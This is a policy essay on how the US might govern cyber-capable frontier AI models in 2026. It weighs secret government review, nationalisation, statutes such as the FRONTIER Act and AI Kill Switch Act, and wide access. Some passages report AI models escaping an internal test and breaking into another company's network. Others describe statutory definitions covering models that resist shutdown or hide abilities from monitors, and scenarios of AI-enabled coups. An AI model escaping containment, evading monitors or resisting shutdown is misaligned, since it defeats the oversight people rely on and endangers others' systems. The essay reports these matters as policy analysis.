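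Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This lets the government test roughly what customers will get, and companies don't have to hand over unfinished work. But it misses the models that companies use internally and may never release, which Rosen and Covino especially wanted CAISI to examine.

The framework's omission of open-weight models is a bigger gap, because nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. American officials can hardly expect a Chinese company to volunteer for an NSA review, but they could ask American developers of open models to do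 so. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry in August that they were considering it.

Companies that weren't invited to the meetings could not prepare for rules they hadn't seen. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies had complained, and that critics warned the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the evaluation criteria, who the trusted partners were or even which companies were involved. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said trusted-partner status might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although companies were unsure how the programme worked.

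The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. This secrecy makes it hard to tell how officials have handled models since September, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November. If VandeHei's unnamed sources are right that the administration has rejected or pulled back unreleased models, officials have in practice been blocking models, although the June order states that it creates no power to do so.

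### Secrecy and public debate

Some critics accept that governments should test these models but object to treating access to them as a matter of national security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this "securitisation". Officials describe something as an urgent threat, which justifies exceptional measures and leaves decisions to a small group exempt from the usual debate and disclosure. Hurel thinks this is happening to frontier AI, and that it shuts most people out of the debate and draws attention away from basic protections such as secure logins and defences against phishing.

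Hurel also expects secrecy to weaken the companies, because without a common standard each one negotiates with the government alone. A company that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply chain risk would struggle to refuse a "voluntary" request for early access. If there were a published standard, the company could cite it when an official asked for more. Hurel contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, a public law that specifies when the EU's AI Office may demand information from a developer or evaluate its model.

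Supporters of the order can reply that a capability threshold can't be fully public. If the NSA published its test, developers could train a model to score just below the limit, and other states could learn which attacks the agency knows about or fears most. Openness may also make companies less willing to cooperate. Hurel herself notes that companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

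The reply is a convincing reason to keep the test itself secret, and Hurel accepts that some material may have to stay classified. But it doesn't justify hiding the whole framework. The government could publish the timetable, the criteria for trusted partners and a way to challenge a decision without revealing any test questions. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios asked about the secrecy, a White House official didn't cite a security risk, but said, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them."

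Hurel also asks whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was just the period the parties could agree on. The May draft reportedly allowed 90 days, and the White House shortened the period because of competition with China, so the 30-day period was probably largely a result of bargaining.

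## The case for government ownership

Even if the government tested cyber-capable models before release, private companies would still control them. Supporters of public ownership think no private company should, however closely officials supervise it. These supporters come from two camps that agree on little else. National security writers expect AI to become a decisive weapon and want the state to command it. Writers on the American left object to a few very rich owners controlling a technology that could put other people out of work or kill them.

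### What nationalisation can mean

Under full nationalisation, the state takes ownership of a company, or of the part that builds AI, and runs it. In a government-led project, the state directs the project and guards the results but hires private companies to do much of the work, as the Pentagon does with aircraft makers. With a public equity stake, the state holds shares while private managers stay in charge. Under soft nationalisation, the state increasingly directs a company through contracts, rules and pressure, without taking any ownership.

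| Form | Ownership | Custody | Release | Use | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | State | State | State | State | The state oversees itself, apart from legislators and courts |
| Government-led project | Companies keep their shareholders; contracts settle who owns the models | State, or contractors under state guard | State | State, with civilian uses left to companies | Mostly state |
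| Public equity stake | Shared | Company | Company, unless the state has enough votes to block it | Company, with the same exception | Some, through shareholders' rights |
| Soft nationalisation | Company | Company | Increasingly state | Shared | Increasingly state |

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places these forms on a continuum and expects Washington to move along it in stages. Officials first demand more information through tests and reports. They then attach conditions to releases, and later bring models into classified work, with priority access to chips and power. A takeover becomes a serious option only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs. The article concludes that soft nationalisation had already begun by June 2026. OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 later that month fits the second stage.

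### The national security case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known case for a state project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he is concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. His argument has five main premises:

1. Superintelligence will decide wars. A lead of a few months could be enough, and by the early 2030s it will probably have made the whole US arsenal obsolete.
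2. Companies can't protect it from foreign spies. That would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, secure buildings and physical defence of data centres, some of which only a government can provide.
3. Democracies put their most powerful weapons under elected governments. No chief executive or nonprofit board has a comparable right to command one.
4. Competing companies will be tempted to neglect safety, and regulation is too slow for a crisis in which the facts change every week.
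5. Only a state can build an alliance of democracies around the technology and stop hostile states and terrorists from getting it.

Aschenbrenner does not have much faith in government, but he calls the project the only sane option among bad ones. He says his main claim is a forecast. He expected some kind of government project by 2027 or 2028, probably a joint venture in which the leading laboratories "voluntarily" merged and Congress provided trillions of dollars for chips and power.

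The idea gained official support in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI (Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a programme, supports the second premise by claiming that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory.

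Aschenbrenner was partly right. He thought the first frightening demonstration might be an AI that hacked critical systems by itself, and he expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027. Mythos Preview and the official scramble after it come close to that. But the companies have not merged. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and the June executive order disclaims even the power to require licenses. The government has gained considerable influence over releases without buying or running a laboratory. His forecast covers another year or two.

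His premises also apply unevenly to the models of 2026. The first is much weaker for these models than for superintelligence, because a hacking model is valuable in a war but doesn't let one nuclear power ignore another's missiles, and OpenAI reportedly matched Mythos Preview within about a month. The fourth has held up better, since Anthropic itself argued in June that a company that paused alone would mainly change who was in the lead. The third hardly depends on superintelligence. In April, a few unelected managers at one company decided which countries' banks and power grids could use the best available tool for finding their own flaws.

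### The democratic case

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) also starts from the third premise, but he doesn't want to win a race. He first cites the industry's own researchers on the danger. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Ackerman concludes that AI is a weapon of mass destruction.

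Ackerman then argues that the companies that own these models can't be trusted with them. OpenAI's board once fired Sam Altman for failing to be "consistently candid", and in Ackerman's view the industry has inflated a bubble that threatens the whole economy. Outsiders can't see into the laboratories, so they can't tell whether the warnings of extinction are sincere or a way to raise share prices. Investors expect AI to do to office workers what deindustrialisation did to factory workers, and the companies are embedding themselves in the national security agencies. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay on Ackerman's site, Forever Wars, began with Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

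Ackerman sees this as a question of sovereignty, because he thinks the technology's owners will govern the public if the public does not govern the technology. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout. Three days later, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on wartime supply, for the takeover.

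One strength of the argument is that it works whether or not the danger is real. The owners are either running an intolerable risk or deceiving the public with false warnings. But distrust of the owners is a reason for some kind of outside control, not necessarily government ownership. Mandatory inspection would also let the public see into the laboratories. Ackerman is less fair when he writes that Anthropic would permit a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. By his own description, the company's draft bill sets the level of harm at which regulators should block a release, without making smaller harms lawful.

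A harder problem is that a seizure in 2026 would give the models to President Trump's administration, even though Ackerman wants a "resurgent American left" to get used to the idea of taking industries from their owners. The security agencies whose ties with the companies alarm him would probably be the first to use the models.

Dustin Guastella, in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the public should own AI because humanity's collective work built it. He supports Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to take half of the largest AI companies, and he wants any taxpayer-funded rescue to give the public ownership, unlike the bank bailouts of 2008. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that the government turn the companies into national laboratories under democratic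 control if they fail in the financial markets. This would be much cheaper than buying them at the top of a boom. However, it would leave hacking models in private hands while a company is thriving, which may be when its models are most dangerous.

The left is divided on nationalization. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies to Guastella that AI is a weapon for cheapening labour and concentrating power, whoever owns it. This is a serious objection to plans for sharing the profits, but a weaker one to public control of a model that can break into a power grid, because it matters a great deal who controls its use.

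### Bills and proposals in 2026

The most developed proposal is Sanders's bill, which he introduced on 18 June. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to the announcement from his office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would manage the shares and use their votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations. New companies would come under the tax once their annual AI sales reached $200 million, notes Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*

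Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. A 5 percent dividend would come to $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. He also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but the design is less certain to achieve this. Shareholders mostly elect directors and seldom vote on whether to release a product. Half of a company's shares may not carry half its votes. In Anthropic's planned structure, one special share outvotes all the others on most questions. To reliably stop a dangerous model, the commission would need powers over that share or directly over releases. The companies would also keep custody of the model weights.

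The bill had no official cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, Fortune (2026) reported. Trump had also suggested a public stake earlier in June, but the White House hadn't said how large it should be or what the government would do with it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, the administration's investment accounts for children. The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but there was no legal mechanism for giving Americans shares in AI companies, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

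Some in the industry were open to discussing how to share AI's gains with the public. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a public wealth fund to spread them, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that taxes on AI companies could pay for a basic income, according to Quartz (2026). In July, Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company, worth about $43 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. That stake would give the government a small share of ownership and almost none of the other four kinds of control.

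A stake can even weaken supervision. If the Treasury earns money whenever OpenAI sells more, officials have a reason to approve a release they should delay. Critics of Trump's plan had broader complaints. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, said it would make "George Orwell blush" (Roytburg, 2026, *Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell blush’*). Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy, which may be fair but doesn't show whether the plan is good.

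Full nationalisation has come up in Congress only as a contingency. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, which the Cairo Review describes as an early sign of contingency planning. No agency has announced a plan to take over an AI laboratory.

### The nuclear precedent

Aschenbrenner and Ackerman both compare AI with nuclear weapons. The United States initially made nuclear technology a state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and put a civilian commission in charge of it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under licence, but the government kept the weapons.

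AI models that can disable hospitals or water systems share some of the danger of nuclear weapons. They also create a similar need for secrecy, because foreign spies want both unpatched flaws and bomb designs, and either can do great harm in the wrong hands. State ownership does not guarantee protection from spies, however. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

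The US government paid for the atomic bomb from the start, so the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 secured something it already had, whereas private investors paid for Mythos Preview and the government would have to buy it or take it. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act early in 2026, Fortune's AI editor observed that the government had funded many other strategically important breakthroughs, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

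A bigger difference is that model weights are a computer file, which can be copied. Plutonium is hard to make and inspectors can weigh it, but an agency that seized every known copy of a model's weights could never be sure there wasn't another. A monopoly also needs some step that rivals can't easily repeat. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that the software developers build around a model to help it work through long tasks isn't such a step, because a few engineers at a startup can write it in months. Advanced chips are a better candidate, but a government wouldn't need to own the laboratories to deny chips to a rival.

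Finally, frontier models already have a mass civilian market, while no power station ran on fission in 1946. The 1954 Act could separate civilian from military uses because reactor fuel is usually far less enriched than bomb material, and inspectors can measure the difference. A cyber-capable model uses the same weights to write a patch and an attack. The nearest equivalent to low-enriched fuel is a model with safeguards, such as Fable 5, but safeguards are the weakest of the available controls.

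Aschenbrenner prefers a comparison with Boeing, which avoids some of these problems. Boeing built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military, then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He expects AI companies to return to civilian products in the same way once the first dangerous period has passed. But he concedes that his project would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a finished one.

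### Concentration of power

Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, so that a very small group could seize power.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that merging the laboratories would make this worse. When several companies have comparable models, each has the experts and the motive to expose wrongdoing by the others, and each must sell its best systems to keep up. A single project could keep its best system to itself. It would also work closely with one president, and fewer outsiders could discover that someone had secretly trained the system to obey a particular person. Forethought concludes that a merger is "probably net bad" but stresses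 its uncertainty.

Aschenbrenner responds that the US military could already seize power, but laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders prevent it, and nobody proposes private nuclear arsenals as a further check. He thinks chief executives with superintelligence would be more likely to try. Congress as a whole didn't know about the Manhattan Project, so to protect against abuse he would involve it in the AI project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

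Aschenbrenner undercuts this answer in his own footnotes, where he writes that a chief executive wouldn't need his staff's cooperation for a coup because AI would have replaced most of them. AI could replace the disobedient generals too. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that such a system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders. Forethought suggests other protections, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, but notes that a government can reverse a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

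Hacking models can't replace an army, but *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* argues that they reduce the number of people needed to disrupt vital digital systems at a critical moment. The essay predicts that rivals and eventually open models will gain the same ability. Each new holder could act as a check on the others but could also plot a coup. Government ownership would reduce the number of possible plotters but make the remaining one, the government, much stronger.

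### Provoking a rival

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, Aschenbrenner's first premise, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and use it to argue against him. China and Russia would then have to treat an American project as a threat to their survival. They might steal the results, which would leave the United States with no lead, or, if security were too good for that, attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three cases in which the rivals would do neither. The rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no reason to race. They might not know how far the project has got, which is implausible for something so large. Or they might think they can win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

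They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each therefore does better to hold back if it expects the other to hold back (10 rather than 2), and to race if it expects the other to race (1 rather than 0). In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better in both cases. The practical problem is then verifying that the other country is holding back.

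The argument depends on a decisive advantage. The models of 2026 don't provide one, so they give Beijing little reason to bomb a data centre. Milder reactions are more likely. Forethought thinks merging American laboratories could lead China to merge its own, try harder to steal model weights or blockade Taiwan, whose factories make most advanced chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

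But an AI race provokes China whether the government or private companies run the laboratories. The Cairo Review notes that Beijing may already see American laboratories as part of a national security project. State ownership could even make restraint easier, because a government that ran its country's only frontier laboratory could agree to a pause without having to persuade several competing companies. It is doubtful, though, that a government would want to pause if it had justified the takeover by the need to beat China.

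### Talent and speed

Pooling every company's chips should make a national project faster, but Forethought expects bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas to offset some of the gain. Researchers who can choose their employer may also not accept the constant surveillance and limits on their freedom to leave that would come with the security Aschenbrenner wants. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, says that promoting national monopolies hasn't reliably made countries more competitive.

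The Manhattan Project is a mixed precedent for government ownership. It succeeded, but officials at first gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research and made him wait months for it. His colleague Leo Szilard thought the authorities' slowness had delayed the work by at least a year. Aschenbrenner tells this story himself and expects the government to be late and clumsy again.

Using contractors would reduce the damage, since researchers could stay with their employers and perhaps keep their shares. Sanders might welcome some delay, but a slower American laboratory would help defenders only if foreign laboratories and criminals slowed down too.

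## The case for rules made by legislatures and checked by courts

Government ownership would give cyber-capable models to whoever runs the executive branch. Supervision by agencies that answer to the president also gives the president considerable power over them. Some critics find this as worrying as leaving the decisions to a company. They want Congress to pass a law setting out the only grounds on which an agency may restrict a model or block its release, and they want courts to hear appeals. The developer would still own the model, hold its weights and make most decisions about release and use. The biggest change would be to oversight, in which legislators, judges and the public would all take part.

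### Why a statute

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the June action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. But he doesn't think this president, or any other, should have sole control over releases. He wants Congress to create a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts, and perhaps a way for Congress to override a restriction.

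Suppose officials block a model because it can break into hospital software. If the government has published its criteria, the developer can test the model against them, improve its filters and apply again. Competitors can check whether officials hold them to the same criteria, and a judge can check whether the evidence supports the decision to block the model. Without published criteria, the developer can only keep asking officials what would satisfy them.

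People with different politics share this complaint. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, objects that nobody knows what a company must do to get approval, and that even the administration doesn't seem to know. The Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, asks who has the final say if government testers and a developer still disagree after 30 days. Its *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and possibly license them.

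In September, 28 groups asked President Trump to publish the August framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) lists signatories including Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the free-market side. They agreed that the rules should be public, which is a much smaller demand than one for a new power to block models.

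### De facto licensing

Conner and the Foundation for American Innovation both argue that the United States already has a licensing system in practice. The argument relies on a sequence of events:

1. On 2 June, Trump set up a review scheme for new models and called it voluntary.
2. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Every other developer could see what officials were able to do to a product.
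3. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI said publicly that customers needed government clearance, Fortune (2026) reported.
4. Officials tested the model further while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company announced a general release after the reported green light.
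5. In August, the administration finished its framework for reviewing later models and kept it secret.

Conner concludes that these steps together function as a licence, although none of them would alone. The government sets the standard and decides who gets a model early and when everyone else can have it. In his view, companies go along because they remember what happened to Anthropic.

The White House rejects this account. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes an official's statement that "no such permission is required or granted." The official pointed to the order's disclaimer on licensing and said companies make the decisions and take part in tests voluntarily.

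The official is right that the order did not require OpenAI to get permission. But Conner is arguing about how a sensible company acts when the government can force its main product off the market in an afternoon, and Altman's memo is better evidence of that than the text of the order. Conner goes too far when he writes that the administration is punishing companies for refusing its requests. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic over a reported jailbreak in models already on sale, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic had refused to hold them back. The best test would be a company that released a covered model against officials' wishes, but none is known to have tried. The case that this amounts to de facto licensing is therefore strong for GPT-5.6 and weaker for the autumn, when Anthropic was still deciding most applications for access to its own models.

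An informal system benefits officials because, when a company accepts a request, nobody has an order to challenge in court. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit scheme that had no basis in a statute.

### How officials could abuse the power

Conner warns that the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic National Committee, without telling anyone. The Republicans could then use a hacking model to find and fix flaws in their email and voter databases months before the Democrats could. Conner also fears that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one in which his family had invested, release its own. Finally, officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics as a condition of release.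 Trump has already issued an executive order against "woke AI".

No public evidence shows that any of these hypothetical abuses has happened, but the administration's record makes them easier to imagine, particularly its treatment of Anthropic after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. The Brennan Center adds that people with access to the president can influence the rules. David Sacks left his post as White House AI adviser in March, but he reportedly helped persuade Trump to delay the order in May and dropped his opposition once the White House shortened the review period. Some AI developers also gave money to Trump or projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions.

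Large companies may not mind this arrangement. Just Security argues that firms confident of their influence can gain more from officials' discretion than from a comprehensive law. Within a day of the order's signing, one law firm was advising companies to approach agencies early and position themselves for trusted-partner status, but smaller developers are less likely to get a meeting.

A statute could address the demands about content by requiring officials to write down every condition they impose. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether the law treats weights as speech.

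### Two bills in the House

On 23 July, members of both parties introduced two bills that would let the government restrict an AI model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the FRONTIER Act with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The table compares the emergency powers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

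| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who could restrict a model | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of CISA |
| Required finding | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" has occurred |
| Duration | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding | No limit |
| Review by the department | Hearing on request, with a decision within 30 days | Petition within 48 hours, with a decision within five days; silence counts as refusal |
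| Review by a court | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days |
| Notice to Congress | A copy of each order within three days | A report on each order |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act would let officials act before anyone is hurt. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident could be a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or one in which it gives help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available. Under the act, the Commerce Department could have intervened in April if it had judged that releasing Mythos Preview to the public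 would put hospitals in immediate danger.

The Homeland Security Department could not have used the AI Kill Switch Act then, because nothing had yet gone wrong. Covered incidents include a loss of control, a model resisting shutdown or hiding its abilities from monitors, and a model doing something its developer or operator did not intend that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The bill excludes whatever happens during structured testing. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's network. Lawyers could dispute whether the testing exclusion applies to a model that has escaped from a test.

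The FRONTIER Act has the better protections against abuse. The Secretary must describe the risk, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, and must show at a hearing that the evidence supports the order. To prevent de facto licensing, one clause would make the Act the only way for any official, "including the President", to limit a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any such action taken outside the Act. Officials could still cite another reason, such as ordinary espionage, and use export controls as they did in June. A company afraid of the administration might also decide not to sue.

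The protections have a large gap at the start. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to decide whether the law itself was constitutional. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last more than twice as long as the 18-day June restrictions on Anthropic, and lapse without a judge considering whether it was justified. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of the order but would not have to publish it.

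Both bills also give the power to a member of the president's cabinet, so neither creates the independent authority that the Brennan Center has in mind. The AI Kill Switch Act relies on CISA, which had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed leader when the Brennan Center wrote in June. Neither bill regulates the choice of trusted partners, so Conner's example of the two party committees would remain possible.

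### State laws

Three states have already passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

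These laws mostly concern disclosure and audits, which could show that a company broke its own safety policy. But the laws don't determine whether a bank in Chicago gets a hacking model before a bank in Albany.

The FRONTIER Act would replace much of this state legislation with national rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office names all three laws as targets of a clause that would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. In return, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside assessor, which would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

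*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critique of the FRONTIER Act, says it is risky to displace working state laws when the federal replacement might fail in court. It also notes that the bill leaves out the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. An employee could report a danger to the new regulator, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it.

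### Congress after the November elections

Neither bill has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reported that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a safety bill in the Senate with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. By then, the chance to pass anything before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

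Democrats won both chambers in November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a note from the law firm WilmerHale, gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto any that pass. With every member voting, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need dozens of Republicans. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will produce a modest law. Trump may be especially likely to veto a bill that limits the president's own discretion.

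Congress can question officials without passing a law. On 3 August, five Democratic senators sent the administration the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), with nine questions about the administration's restrictions on models. They asked which laws officials were relying on, how a company could appeal, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked about changes to models that officials had requested informally while a company faced possible export controls. They gave the administration 30 days to reply and called for a public framework set by statute.

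The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions help China. The share price of one Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the June shutdown, though it may have risen for other reasons. The company that OpenAI's models broke into had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused too many of its requests, but those refusals came from the American developers' own safeguards rather than government restrictions. Still, a hospital that plans to build its defences around an American model has good reason to worry if officials can withdraw it without notice.

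The five senators were in the minority and could not force anyone to answer. In mid-October, Conner was still asking who had access to the framework. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which don't need the president's signature. WilmerHale expects hearings on export controls, cybersecurity and the independence of the government's AI testing centre. It also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, since they may have to explain them to Congress.

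### The suit against the developers

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

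The suit gives the public a way to challenge the companies while Congress is deadlocked. But a judge would have to settle national policy under a law written for ordinary commerce, with no legislated standard for how dangerous a model must be before its development should stop. Because the suit is against the companies, even a complete victory would not reveal how federal officials choose who gets a model.

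### Speed and secrecy

An obvious weakness of this approach is that it is slow. The FRONTIER Act gives large developers a year to publish their safety frameworks. At the pace Rosen and Covino estimate, model performance would double about three times in that year.

Supporters can reply that a law may take years to pass and still allow quick action afterwards. For example, a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would take effect as soon as the developer received it. But details written into a law go out of date. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally good hacking models with less computing power, some dangerous models will fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

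Several proposals partly address the worry that public criteria would give away the NSA's test. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. The September letter also accepts that the government may withhold some details. The FRONTIER Act would allow redactions in published orders if the Secretary explained them, and Congress could receive classified material separately.

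Appeals are harder to reconcile with secrecy. At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to give the developer "all information" behind the order, with no exception for intelligence. An official whose evidence came from a spy inside a foreign hacking unit might prefer to call the company and ask for a delay rather than issue an order.

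## The case for wide access

Supporters of wide access want cyber-capable models to reach as many people as possible. Company boards, agencies and legislatures all have claims to draw up a list of approved users, but these supporters would prefer no list, or only a temporary one. They want governments to work on repairing software instead of choosing who gets the models. Some only want companies to sell hosted models to everyone, while others want developers to publish the weights.

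### What defenders need

A hospital has to close every way into its network, because an attacker needs only one. If most hospitals can't get the best tool for finding their flaws, attackers benefit. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that as many defenders as possible should have these tools, "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way". He compares this with open-source software and with bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Both make some flaws public, so attackers may see them, but he thinks they make everyone more resilient.

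The imbalance is also an argument against wide access. If the attacker and the hospital get the same model on the same day, the attacker still needs only one flaw. Supporters therefore have to show that defenders would benefit more from the model than attackers would.

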